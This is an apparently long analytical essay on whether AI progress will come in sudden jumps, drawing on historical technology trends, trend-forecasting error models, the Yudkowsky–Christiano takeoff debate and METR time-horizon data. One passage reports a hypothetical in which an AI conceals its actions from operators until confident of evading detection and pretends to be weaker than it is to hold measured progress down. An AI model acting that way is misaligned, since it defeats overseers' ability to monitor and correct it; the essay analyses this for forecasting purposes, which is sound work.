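The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. As far as Grace can tell, it was built because the celebrated engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it was a good idea. Brunel designed it to carry passengers to the Far East, but there was never enough demand. It sailed the Atlantic instead, where it could not compete with the ships already in service. Its owners never filled its cargo holds, lost money for years and sold it in 1864. When a rock tore a gash in its hull, the ship was too big for the usual repair methods.

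The Great Eastern proved useful for laying the 1866 telegraph cable. But by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years, so shipowners could learn very little from the jump in size about the ships they would soon be using.

The Paris Gun was similar. German forces used it in the First World War to shell Paris from about 120 kilometres away, with shells that rose about 42 kilometres. The shells were small, the barrel needed frequent replacement, and the gun was too inaccurate to target anything smaller than a city. The army wanted to frighten Parisians, and the altitude record was a by-product.

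### What the count can and cannot show

AI Impacts found at least one clear jump equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate in 12 of its 38 trends, or 32%. The researchers looked for technologies that seemed abrupt, so they call their figures a loose upper bound on the chance that an arbitrary trend contains such a jump.

In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to get closer to a base rate by looking at 50 technologies that he thought were roughly a random sample. He put the share with a big discontinuity between 8% and 24%. A reply to the post notes that AI Impacts had investigated eight of the 50 and found large, clear jumps in three. It adds that a category as broad as robotics contains many technologies, so the share for any single technology is probably a good deal lower.

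In 2018 AI Impacts described the base rate of large discontinuities as "extremely low". Two years later, the count led Grace to write that they were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. An average trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a clear jump equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate, or about 2% over twenty years. Such jumps accounted for about 14% of the progress in an average trend.

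Forecasters can't simply apply these rates to AI, because many AI metrics grow too fast for a century of progress to be a useful measure. The study included two AI trends, chess ratings and the share of photographs that programs labelled wrongly, and neither had a jump equal to even ten years of progress. For the photographs, the researchers had only two years of earlier competition results to extrapolate from.

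The total of 88 also exaggerates how widespread jumps were. Four overlapping measures of the height of buildings and other structures had between five and eight jumps each, and two measures of the size of British warships had 17 between them. These six trends, which cover only structures and warships, supplied roughly half the total. All 17 warship jumps disappear if the researcher fits a hyperbola to the data instead of a straight line or an exponential.

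### Where the jumps fell

AI Impacts' classification of its metrics gives some support to the idea that people's goals matter.

| Type of metric | Trends | Jumps of 10+ years per trend | Trends with a jump of 100+ years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products, such as ship size | 16 | 4.6 | 69% |
| Technical features, such as light intensity | 8 | 1.0 | 38% |
| Performance of products, such as cotton cleaned per person per day | 6 | 0.3 | 0% |
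| All others | 8 | 0.6 | 13% |

The study had only six metrics close to a product's purpose, but these jumped much less often than metrics of other features. It also had just three metrics of overall value, such as the price of books. None of these jumped, but they were especially hard to measure, so the researchers could easily have missed a jump.

The researchers did not measure how much effort went into each metric, and Grace lists the effect of effort as an open question, so the evidence on that part of the argument comes from individual cases. The pyramid and the *Great Eastern* probably depended on the wishes of very few people. Korzekwa (2022) writes in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* that many record buildings and ships seem to have appeared because somebody had the means and desire to build big, using existing methods and materials. YBCO, a superconductor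 with a threshold above 90 kelvins, came from basic research in a field whose leading theory seemed to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvins.

The transatlantic flight of 1919 resembles the telegraph. Planes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't compete with ships for the Atlantic speed record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When they reached that range, the record rose about fourfold at once because of the speed they had already gained.

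For ballistic missiles, physics ties range to speed. If one ignores air resistance and the curve of the Earth, an object launched at 45 degrees that lands a distance *R* away has an average ground speed of:

speed = √(*g* × *R* ÷ 2)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,600 miles the speed is about 7,000 knots, while the record for carrying a military load across the Atlantic was 288 knots. Any ballistic missile that made the crossing in the 1950s would therefore have broken the record by a factor of more than 20. Grace points out that a forecaster who followed rocket speeds could have predicted this jump before it happened.

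The missile is harder to dismiss than the pyramid because governments cared a great deal about how fast they could deliver a weapon. The same goes for nuclear weapons and the 1866 cable. All three had few useful intermediate stages that more effort could have reached.

Jumps in the historical data often came with lasting changes in the pace of progress. By Grace's quick count, 15 of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. A jump is therefore a reason to take seriously the possibility of faster progress afterwards. The pace can also change without a large jump, as it did with land speed records. Around the time jet-propelled cars arrived, the record's average rise went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year, but no single record was more than ten years ahead of the long-run linear trend.

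### First versions are usually poor

Most dates in the list of ten mark the first time something worked at all. Korzekwa, who helped run the investigation, found that first versions of major technologies almost always had little practical value. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first non-stop transatlantic flight took the shortest reasonable route and ended in a crash landing in Ireland. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin produced too little of the drug to save its first patient, and the spot from the first laser was too dim to photograph for publication.

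Korzekwa's explanation is that inventors who want to reach a milestone improve the property they need and sacrifice the others. To fly a First World War bomber across an ocean, they needed range and could give up its ability to carry bombs. Building a crude version also teaches people how to build a practical one.

If this pattern holds for AI, major new capabilities will first appear in systems that are generally poor, and people will have some time to react. That time has varied a lot. The first Atlantic cable came eight years before one that lasted, but doctors successfully used a laser for eye surgery within 18 months of its invention.

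The first nuclear weapon broke the pattern. The Manhattan Project had to produce a usable weapon quickly, in secret and from extremely scarce materials, so its engineers solved many practical problems before they tested anything. Korzekwa takes this as a warning that if a government spends billions on an important AI capability, the first version might already be advanced enough to pose a major global risk.

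Korzekwa also noticed that progress often speeds up after a major advance, and that less famous advances often come shortly before the famous one. Telecommunications performance went from doubling every six years to doubling every two after the introduction of fibre optics, though progress in computer hardware stayed remarkably smooth through several changes in the underlying technology. Explosive argon flashes were already extremely bright before the laser, and a syphilis treatment that preceded penicillin was effective enough to be called a "magic bullet".

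Experts tend to disagree about what will work until somebody demonstrates it. Few of the people racing to build a laser expected the winning design to succeed, and some Manhattan Project scientists expected their bomb to fail completely. Expert disagreement about whether a particular approach will lead to powerful AI is therefore weak evidence that success is far away.

These four points are impressions rather than statistical findings. Korzekwa puts the chance that at least one is mostly wrong at about 50%, and acknowledges that the sample favours technologies people already suspected of discontinuous progress.

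### Choosing the metric afterwards

Critics object that a historian can make almost any jump disappear by changing the metric, the time window or the definition of the first version. Steam power seems to have taken many centuries to become useful if its history starts with the steam-driven devices of antiquity, but its first version was already a commercial success if the history starts with Thomas Newcomen's engine, which pumped water out of coal mines. The claim that every technology progressed smoothly on some metric is almost impossible to refute, so it doesn't help forecasters.

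Researchers can hide a jump or create one by their choice of metric. The nuclear case is open to the first criticism, because AI Impacts looked into the cost of explosives after it knew that power per kilogram had jumped. The second risk arises in its study of message speed across the Atlantic. AI Impacts calls its choice of a 140-character message somewhat arbitrary, and it expected a metric restricted to the Atlantic to be more prone to jumps than message speed in general. The best protection against both errors is to choose the metric and the trend before knowing the result, and to prefer a metric that many people already pay to improve.

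Some critics think that trends were the wrong evidence to use for nuclear weapons. Physicists can calculate how much energy fission can release by comparing the mass of uranium with the masses of the atoms it splits into, and no curve fitted to chemical explosives contains that information. This is a good point about nuclear weapons, but nobody has found a similar calculation that gives the capabilities of a future AI system.

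### How forecasting rules did on past data

A trend forecast can be badly wrong even without a dramatic jump. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six forecasting rules on the costs of 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. It used hindcasting, which means choosing a past date, fitting the rule only to data from before that date, and comparing its forecasts with what happened next.

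Under the generalised form of Moore's law, costs fall by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law, also called the experience curve, forecasts costs from cumulative production instead of time. The other rules used annual production, combined several of these quantities, or applied Wright's law with a one-year lag. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law not far behind. A rule that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that the team dropped it from the main comparison.

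Wright's and Moore's laws did about equally well because production usually grew exponentially too. With *t* for time in years, suppose that:

cost ∝ e to the power −*at*

cumulative production ∝ e to the power *gt*

Then eliminating *t* gives Wright's law:

cost ∝ cumulative production to the power −*a*/*g*

For example, if costs fall by 10% a year and cumulative production doubles every three years, each doubling cuts costs by 27%, so both laws describe the same curve. They give different forecasts only when production growth changes, and the data contained too few such changes to show which law forecasts better. A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts.

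Extrapolating trends in calendar time worked well while production kept growing, but that is little evidence that similar trends in AI would continue if growth in computing power and research slowed.

Forecast errors also differed about ten times as much between technologies as between the rules, so how erratic a technology is matters more for accuracy than which rule a forecaster uses. To show how uncertainty grows, Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from home solar systems. They forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for 2020, with an expected error of about a factor of two in either direction, and 2 cents for 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

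### How errors grow with time

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for the size of such errors. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a steady amount μ, plus a random shock with standard deviation *K*. The effects of shocks last, so costs have no tendency to return to an old trend line after a surprise. A forecaster should therefore start from the latest value:

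forecast = latest log cost + estimated μ × τ

where τ is the number of years ahead. The forecast can go wrong because of future shocks, and because the estimate of μ is wrong. If the shocks are independent, their variances add up to *K*²τ. An estimate of μ from *m* yearly changes has a variance of *K*²/*m*, and the forecaster multiplies the mistake by τ, which adds *K*²τ²/*m*. Together:

error variance = *K*² × (τ + τ²/*m*)

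With 16 years of data, the variance four years ahead is *K*² × (4 + 1), so the typical error is √5 × *K*, or 2.2*K*. Sixteen years ahead, the variance is *K*² × (16 + 16) and the typical error is 5.7*K*. Half of that variance comes from not knowing the true slope.

Real shocks are correlated, so an unusually good year tends to precede another good one. To match the errors in their data, Farmer and Lafond carry 63% of each year's shock over into the next year's change, which nearly doubles the error variance. The table applies the model with and without this carryover to solar modules, whose costs fell by about 10% a year with a *K* of 0.15, for a hypothetical forecaster with 16 years of data.

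| Years ahead | Typical error, independent shocks | Typical error, correlated shocks | Solar forecast typically off by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.2*K* | 2.9*K* | 1.5 |
| 16 | 5.7*K* | 7.6*K* | 3.1 |

The last column uses the correlated version. If the trend held for 16 years, costs would fall about fivefold, so a forecast with a threefold error would be far off but still useful. Using all 33 years of data, Farmer and Lafond gave solar modules only about a 5% chance of costing as much in 2030 as in 2013.

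They tested the method on 53 technologies, with more than 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. When they allowed for correlated shocks, forecast errors grew about as predicted and had roughly the predicted spread. Forecasts improved with more past data, at least up to 16 years, the longest period in their main comparison. At the longest horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

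Fast-moving technologies were also less predictable. With the rate of improvement in logarithms, a straight-line fit gives:

*K* ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly rate of improvement

For a metric that doubles every year, the rate is 0.69 and *K* is about 0.55. With 16 years of data and independent shocks, a four-year forecast would typically be off by a factor of 3.4, while the metric's expected growth would be 16-fold. With only five years of data, which is closer to what is available for many AI metrics, the typical error rises to a factor of 4.4. Correlated shocks would make both errors larger.

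The hindcasts probably make extrapolation look somewhat better than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13, including nuclear electricity, because their costs had not fallen clearly enough over the whole period. Someone making a real forecast can't exclude such technologies, because they can't know in advance which trends will fade.

### What these models assume about jumps

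Farmer and Lafond's basic model draws shocks from a normal distribution, which makes very large surprises almost impossible. A shock would have to be nearly seven times *K* to put solar modules ten years ahead of trend in a single year. The chance of that is less than one in ten billion, yet AI Impacts counted 88 jumps of at least ten years in its 38 trends.

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers measured. AI Impacts sought out abrupt cases and often measured size, speed or height. Farmer and Lafond took whatever cost data they could get for improving technologies, and cost is close to what buyers care about. Most of their series also follow one kind of product that was already on sale, so they are poorly suited to showing when a new technology replaces an old one. Within those limits, Farmer and Lafond found little sign of extreme shocks. They did not model sudden changes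 of trend separately, but their data contained several, and the errors they measured include the effects of those changes.

A jump can also distort later forecasts. Farmer and Lafond estimate the yearly rate from the first and last values in the period:

estimated μ = (latest log cost − log cost *m* years ago) ÷ *m*

Suppose a 16-year period contains one jump worth ten extra years of progress. The period then shows 26 years' worth of progress, so the estimated rate is 63% too high if the jump was a one-off. A forecaster who used that rate after the *Great Eastern* would have greatly overestimated later progress. After YBCO, when the pace of progress rose about fourteenfold, even the higher rate would have been too low.

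## The case for a large jump on the way to powerful AI

Large jumps are rare in the history of technology, but AI might differ from earlier technologies such as ships and solar panels in a way that makes a jump more likely. In 2018, AI Impacts reviewed the reasons people had given for expecting a jump around the development of AGI. It found none of them convincing, but noted that many people who think about the question disagree and called the matter open. Each reason conflicts with at least one of the three assumptions behind extrapolation: that there are many separate ways to improve a metric, that people make the best improvements first, and that many people are trying to improve it.

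### Humans and apes

The best-known argument for a jump starts from human evolution:

1. Humans and chimpanzees split from a common ancestor only about seven million years ago, and their brains are still very similar.
2. Humans nevertheless achieve vastly more, including science, cities and spacecraft.
3. So a small change to a mind can produce an enormous gain in what it can do.
4. AI developers keep changing artificial minds, and may come upon a change of this kind.

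The case for a large jump holds that one improvement to a mind can outweigh everything that came before it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that the step from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee roughly quadrupled the number of neurons and made little difference to the world. The step from chimpanzee to human roughly quadrupled it again, and humans took over the planet. That second step took seven million years, which is 1.4% of the time since the Cambrian period, when animal life diversified. The same share of AI's history since 1955 is about one year, though the essay admits that this comparison is forced.

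Christiano replies that human achievement jumped because evolution had not been selecting for the things humans excel at. Evolution favours whatever helps an individual leave descendants in its present surroundings, regardless of later benefits. A chimpanzee that teaches others a useful trick barely benefits, even if its group would benefit greatly over many generations. There may therefore have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology but that evolution did not favour. AI companies want useful systems from the start, so he expects them to make such changes as soon as they can.

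In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo points out that this reply depends on two claims. The first is that simple changes were available that would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, meaning knowledge that individuals learn from each other and add to. The second is that AI developers will keep pursuing every simple but powerful change to their systems. Ngo gives these claims probabilities of 50% and 30%. If they are independent, Christiano's reply has a 15% chance of holding completely. Ngo calls his numbers very rough, though, and the estimate moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

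The claim about chimpanzees matters because culture may be nearly useless to an animal with a poor memory or weak social skills. A small improvement in either could then suddenly make culture useful, regardless of what evolution was selecting for. Ngo puts a 40% chance on this being the main reason other animals lack advanced culture. He gives 45% to Christiano's explanation, that evolution didn't select for it directly, and 15% to the possibility that it was too complex for them to acquire.

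Ngo's evidence that culture can quickly become more useful includes work by Lewis and Laland on how accurately animals copy each other. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, and one failure loses it, then:

average number of learners up to the first failure = 1 ÷ (1 − *p*)

The formula gives a chain of 10 learners at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%, so culture becomes much more valuable as copying approaches perfection. But the curve has no break, and someone tracking the error rate would see the chain double in length each time errors halved. The formula is better evidence for rapid growth than for a discontinuity.

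In *Are there simple changes to chimps ...*, Ngo asks whether usefulness rose abruptly because evolution took an unusual route through the space of possible minds, or whether it would rise abruptly on any route. AI developers can choose a different route from evolution's, but they can't avoid an abrupt rise if every route has one.

AI researchers may also miss things for as long as evolution did. Ngo's example is neural networks, which they dismissed after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of such networks. He also doubts that anyone would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from culture without first seeing an example.

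Yudkowsky thinks what evolution happened to find matters more than what it was selecting for. Brains that evolved for chipping hand-axes and outwitting rivals can also design nuclear plants, so he concludes that a modest change can produce competence in many fields at once. He doubts that the change was mainly in size, because elephant brains weigh three to four times as much as human ones, and a large dinosaur could have supported a bigger brain more easily than an ape could. Christiano thinks size, or the number of neurons, explains most of the difference. He suggests that elephants need much of their brains to run their large bodies, and points out that brains had been growing faster and faster in both primates and birds long before humans appeared.

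If brain size was what mattered, this suggests that AI should improve disproportionately with more hardware. But AI Impacts observes that developers would then be using enormous amounts of hardware well before AGI, since nobody would put off such a cheap improvement.

Quintin Pope offers a different explanation in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* Humans pass on what they learn as well as their genes, whereas nearly everything other animals learn is lost when they die. If that explains most of the human advantage, AI is unlikely to repeat the jump in the same way, because language models already start from a huge store of written human knowledge.

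AI Impacts would find the argument more compelling if individual humans proved radically better than apes on measures that evolution had been selecting for, even indirectly. It would also want to know how much of human success comes from individual ability and how much from sharing discoveries. Until those questions are answered, human evolution mainly shows that a small change can cause a jump in a metric that no process was optimizing. It supports a jump in practical metrics only if culture was beyond chimpanzees' abilities or useless to them, and not if evolution merely hadn't selected for it.

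### One missing algorithm

Suppose that general intelligence depends on a single simple idea. People tend to find simple ideas in one step or a few, so if the idea is also very valuable, each step must bring a large gain. AI would therefore jump when somebody found the missing idea. This supposition conflicts with the assumption that there are many separate ways to improve AI.

AI Impacts lists some reasons to suspect that intelligence depends on a single simple idea. Intelligence evolved relatively quickly, and a large class of intellectual work may require little beyond the mental moves needed to play Go. Deep learning might already be that idea, in which case developers mainly need more hardware and some adjustments, and progress should be steadier.

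It answers that people have invented many simple things before, and large jumps are still rare. Its conclusion would change if there were strong reason to think that intelligence is simple even compared with other inventions, and if simple inventions turned out to have caused jumps that its historical search missed.

Rob Bensinger, who took part in some of the 2021 discussions between Yudkowsky and Christiano, objected to this use of history. He argued that whether a short algorithm for human-level reasoning exists is a fact about computer science, and that the lengths of bridges have no bearing on it. Carl Shulman, another participant, answered that past inventions, including those in computer science, show that so much progress rarely depends on one idea. Shulman does expect AI to greatly speed up its own development, but thinks a huge algorithmic leap at the same moment would be an additional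 coincidence. Bensinger is right that a base rate can't rule out such an algorithm. But nobody has given specific evidence that one exists, so forecasters have little besides the base rate to go on.

Yudkowsky compares the missing idea to a trick such as batch normalisation, without which some AI systems don't work at all. Christiano expects this to happen to individual projects all the time, but not to the best systems, because their developers have already made the easy improvements.

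The closest real case is the transformer, which proved very important but caused no clear jump when it appeared, partly because training budgets were still small. A single algorithm is more likely to cause a jump in practical metrics if researchers find it late, when plenty of hardware is already available to run it.

### Spare hardware

A hardware overhang is existing computing power that nobody yet knows how to use well. Chips become cheaper and more plentiful whether or not researchers find a better method. If a new method can put all that hardware to use at once, its first good version will run on a large scale, and the longer researchers take to find it, the bigger the jump will be. This conflicts with the assumption that the best improvements come first, because an undiscovered idea can become more valuable every year.

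Ngo adds that the effect depends on whether insight and compute are substitutes or complements. Growing compute makes progress smoother if they are substitutes, because it fills the gaps between insights, but less even if they are complements, because an insight is worth more when there is more compute to apply it to. Ngo guesses that AI has moved from substitutes towards complements. Older systems relied on knowledge of a particular subject, while newer ones use general methods that benefit from large amounts of compute. He is very uncertain about this, and suggests that forecasters compare AI with other fields where a key resource was getting exponentially cheaper, such as those that depend on DNA sequencing.

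The transformer's estimated advantage over the LSTM grew from 77-fold at 2017 training budgets to 352-fold at 2023 budgets, equivalent to 3.1 and 4.2 years of compute growth. If researchers had found the transformer six years later, the jump would therefore have been over four times as large in compute, but equivalent to only about one more year of compute growth. These rough figures suggest that a delay in finding an innovation can enlarge the jump without making it equivalent to decades of growth.

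AI Impacts also considers the argument that whoever finds the first design for AGI should have enough hardware to train it quickly and run a vast number of copies. This is because searching for a good design probably takes much more compute than training one system, and training takes much more than running it. As with rapid copying, AI Impacts thinks having this much hardware can enlarge a jump but not cause one, though it says it may have misunderstood a stronger form of the argument.

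Yudkowsky described such a case in 2021. Someone combines perception, memory and a few other abilities into a working general intelligence, which may at first be no more capable than a person. But developers can make it 100 times larger by using 100 times as many chips, and run some of its thoughts 10,000 times faster than a brain could. It then has more brainpower than people put into designing it.

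The amount of spare hardware depends on what the chips are already doing. If companies are already training the largest models they can afford, a new method mostly replaces an older one on the same machines, and the gain is the difference between the two. That could still be a large jump in practical metrics, since customers would benefit as soon as a company released the new model. The argument from spare hardware assumes less about the nature of intelligence than the other arguments for a jump, but it does assume that an important method remains undiscovered while many people are looking for it.

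### Abilities with no earlier history

A new technology might "start high" on some metric instead of growing gradually from zero. AI Impacts illustrates this with the first roller coaster, which raised the number of roller coasters from zero to one and the most joy anyone had ever had from a roller coaster from zero to some positive amount. Similarly, early aeroplanes were about 40 feet wide because nobody began with tiny flying machines and gradually enlarged them. If wingspan can start high, so might a metric that matters to society. The assumption that many people are already trying to improve the metric would then fail, because nobody can work steadily on a metric that doesn't yet exist.

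AGI might be especially likely to arrive in a large jump because it would be so new, and because a fully developed version would be so powerful that even a minimal one might have a large effect. It might also be impossible to make a poor but useful version, just as a half-finished word processor would be useless to a writer.

AI Impacts argues that an important new ability would also show up in a broader metric such as profit. It also says it knows of no tendency for technologies that end up very important to begin with bigger jumps. Of the jumps of more than ten years' progress that it had documented at the time, only nuclear weapons seemed very important, while superconductors, rocket cars and somewhat faster aeroplanes did not. Humans also show that a limited general intelligence can function and need not become far more intelligent soon afterwards. AI Impacts would reconsider if someone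 found a technology that started high on an important metric without causing a jump in any broader one, or if valuable technologies turned out to start high often.

The point about broader metrics doesn't cover one of Yudkowsky's examples well, in which an AI wants to do something its operators would prevent. While it can hide only 95% of what its actions mean, it will expect to be caught and do nothing, but it may act once it is very confident of hiding everything. Its behaviour therefore changes suddenly even though its skill at concealment improves gradually. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* adds that such an AI might pretend to be weaker than it was, which would keep measured progress below the true level until it no longer needed to pretend.

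In that case, profits and test scores would give little warning, and the eventual jump would affect things people care about very much. The argument holds only if the AI has such goals, understands its situation and can deceive its testers. Otherwise, starting high mostly produces jumps in technical metrics, such as the width of a flying machine.

### Abilities that nobody was aiming at

Developers train AI on goals they can measure, such as predicting text, and hope that more useful abilities will follow. If an important ability appears only as a side effect, nobody will have been working to improve it, so it can improve suddenly. Similarly, evolution selected brains for survival, and the ability to do physics emerged as a side effect.

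Ngo calls this problem "capabilities misspecification". People choose the broad design of a neural network, but an automatic training process sets the details, which nobody understands well. Developers may know which abilities they want but still be unable to give good feedback on them or build the right training environments. If companies reach AGI by training on easily measured tasks and hoping the skills carry over, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, their desire to build useful systems will do less to prevent a jump than Christiano expects.

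Christiano accepts that a single training process can change direction in this way, but says the AI field as a whole doesn't, because when one method misses something valuable, other researchers can pursue it. Ngo thinks this may have been true so far, but expects the problem to grow as systems apply their skills more widely and in ways that people don't understand.

A jump in an ability that nobody was aiming at would show up first in a technical metric, such as a test score that no developer had been trying to raise. If the ability was valuable, companies would start measuring it and working on it, so later progress should be steadier. People can also make up for an AI's weak points, as Ngo mentions. This means an AI can be useful before it is good at every part of a job, whereas a wild animal has to do everything for itself.

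The assumption that many people are trying to improve an ability is a reason to expect steady progress in abilities people want, but a much weaker reason to expect it in harmful ones. No customer pays for an AI that is better at deceiving its operators, so competition between sellers does nothing to make progress in deception gradual.

### Whether precursors have any effect

In September 2021, Yudkowsky went through Christiano's 2018 case for gradual progress line by line, and the two then argued about it in a series of online chats. Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the transcripts that autumn. One session, published on 25 November, also included the forecaster Ajeya Cotra; MIRI (2021) describes it as a follow-up to the first.

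Yudkowsky accepts that people can always find precursors to a powerful technology afterwards, but he thinks these precursors often have no practical effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their successful aeroplane, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. An hour before the first nuclear reactor started its chain reaction in Chicago, its pile of uranium and graphite was almost ready but produced hardly any power.

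The reactor shows how a smooth change in one quantity can produce a threshold in another. Let *k* be the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. After *n* rounds:

number of fissions in the round = starting number × *k* to the power *n*

After 10,000 rounds, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its starting size if *k* is 0.999 and grows about 22,000-fold if *k* is 1.001. Yudkowsky expects something similar from a self-improving AI, which may achieve little until each improvement leads to more than one further improvement.

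Here the technical metric, *k*, changes smoothly, but the practical one, power, rises sharply once *k* passes a threshold. The nuclear bomb showed the reverse pattern, since its explosive power per kilogram jumped but the cost of that power did not. A physicist who tracked *k* could still tell that the threshold was near, because below it each initial fission leads to a total of 1 ÷ (1 − *k*) fissions, which is 10 when *k* is 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. AI forecasters have no agreed equivalent of *k*, and don't know what value would be critical.

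Christiano thinks precursors are useless mainly in fields where few people work. The first aeroplane had little effect on travel. Aeroplanes became important only after years of improvement, and as they did, more people and money came into the field. He describes this as a change from innovation to industry, and thought in 2021 that deep learning was already well into that change. He expected coding assistants to be poor at first, then slightly better, and to speed up programming a great deal before AI could take over the world. The atomic bomb was the most abrupt case he could imagine AI resembling, and even that took years and tens of billions of dollars.

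Yudkowsky's best answer is that a field can be crowded without anybody working on the approach that succeeds. Governments and companies were spending heavily on transport when the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, and on software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but very little of that money went to flying machines or Go programs. As Yudkowsky sees it, Christiano's view requires that nobody can spend $1 billion on the path to AGI before somebody else has spent $100 million on it. That would be true only if most investors already knew the right path. This is a serious objection to the assumption that many people are trying, and it applies to practical metrics as well as technical ones. The objection is weaker if AGI comes from enlarging the kinds of models companies already sell, and stronger if it needs a method that most of them ignore.

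Go was the case they examined most closely. Before checking the numbers, Christiano had guessed that DeepMind's programs were roughly on trend after allowing for spending. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. By DeepMind's estimate, its best program in 2017 was about 3,200 points stronger than a leading program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, so it came 11 years early. After allowing for faster hardware and for flaws in the rating method, Christiano settled on about ten years, which he agreed was much more than he had first thought.

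AI Impacts also uses ten years of progress as its threshold for a substantial jump. It had said that one such jump in recent AI, on a metric that people had already put some effort into, would make it expect more jumps near AGI. Go arguably qualifies, since programmers had worked on it for decades. Christiano still sees Go as a neglected field, where a better program was not worth much money and a large team overtook individuals and small groups.

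### Why they struggled to find a bet

Christiano was frustrated that Yudkowsky kept citing past surprises as evidence for his view, and offered to bet on almost any question about AI. They found very few questions on which they disagreed. Both were inclined to extend existing trends for the next few years, and each thought the present world fitted his own view. Yudkowsky thought a trend might continue or break, but could seldom say which one would break or when. His most distinctive prediction was hard to bet on, because by the time he won it would be too late to collect. He expected AI to become overwhelmingly powerful before it had much effect on economic output, partly because regulation would hold back weaker systems.

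Christiano suggested combining several unlikely events to compare their views. Suppose Yudkowsky gives each of five surprises a 20% chance and Christiano gives each 5%. If the surprises are independent, the chance that none happens is 77% by Christiano's estimates and 33% by Yudkowsky's. If none happens, an observer who had trusted them equally should trust Christiano about 2.4 times as much as Yudkowsky. But this requires Yudkowsky to name the surprises in advance, which he found hard.

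Yudkowsky and Christiano did describe what would count as evidence for each side. In a comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a post by Christiano from February 2022, Yudkowsky listed events that would fit Christiano's view better than his own: ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year, someone spending $10 trillion on training one model, or the world economy doubling within a four-year period before AI ended the world. Christiano was willing to bet on rapid economic growth, but didn't expect the other two before AI became dangerous. He would lean towards Yudkowsky's view if AI could run factories that build more factories and yet barely affected the economy, or if it could replace programmers while investment in improving it was still small. A single DeepMind demonstration worth ten times the company's research costs would also move him towards that view.

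Yudkowsky and Christiano's clearest technical disagreement was about new algorithms. Christiano read the paper that introduced the transformer as showing that the new design was worth about a 100-fold increase in compute for English-to-German translation and about a 10-fold increase for English-to-French. He didn't expect more gains that large on problems many people cared about. He said that within a few years he would be very surprised if one clever idea helped as much as a fourfold increase in compute, unless finding it had taken a large share of the field's total effort. Yudkowsky expected more gains as large as the transformer's.

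Later events support Yudkowsky somewhat on this point. Training models to reason at length improved some test results about as much as a tenfold increase in compute would have. But large companies did that work, so it may not count as a cheap idea. The n-gram hints that made the NanoGPT speedrun almost six times faster in October 2026 were cheap, but they improved the record in a small contest rather than a commercial product.

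Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on one formal disagreement, about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano recorded an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky had said at least 16%. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level under the same rules as the students. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the model did so without a narrow method made for the task. According to a comment under his post, Christiano confirmed the outcome.

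Yudkowsky had given the outcome a probability of 16%, twice Christiano's 8%, so he earned what Christiano called one bit of credit. Christiano had written beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. He had also warned that the bet was weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in fields where many people work, because few people had worked on automated proofs and there was almost no trend to extrapolate.

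The gold medal came sooner than Christiano expected, but Google DeepMind's systems had already reached silver-medal level in 2024. Shortly before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* called the baseline high. The result is therefore better evidence that Christiano underestimated the pace of AI progress than that AI had made a sudden jump.

They had also discussed the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that a computer would prove it before world output was growing by a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky thought a proof before such rapid growth would fit his view better than Christiano's. But he put the chance of a proof before AI ended the world at only about 40% if the end came within five years, and 65% if it came much later. Christiano said a proof before rapid growth would not surprise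 him much, because he didn't know how closely skill at formal mathematics would track economic usefulness.

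## How AI metrics have moved from 2019 to 2026

When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated in 2021, nobody had a long-running measure of general AI capability, but forecasters now have several. Most of these measures have kept rising, and most have risen faster since about 2024, so anyone who extended the older trends would have underestimated recent progress.

### The time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in a March 2025 paper. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) found that the best models at the time, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, and that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They noted that growth might have sped up in 2024.

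In January 2026 METR re-estimated 14 models on its enlarged suite of 228 tasks. The table compares the doubling times from the two suites.

| Models released | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, enlarged suite | Yearly growth, enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

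The two figures for the whole period match partly because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them.

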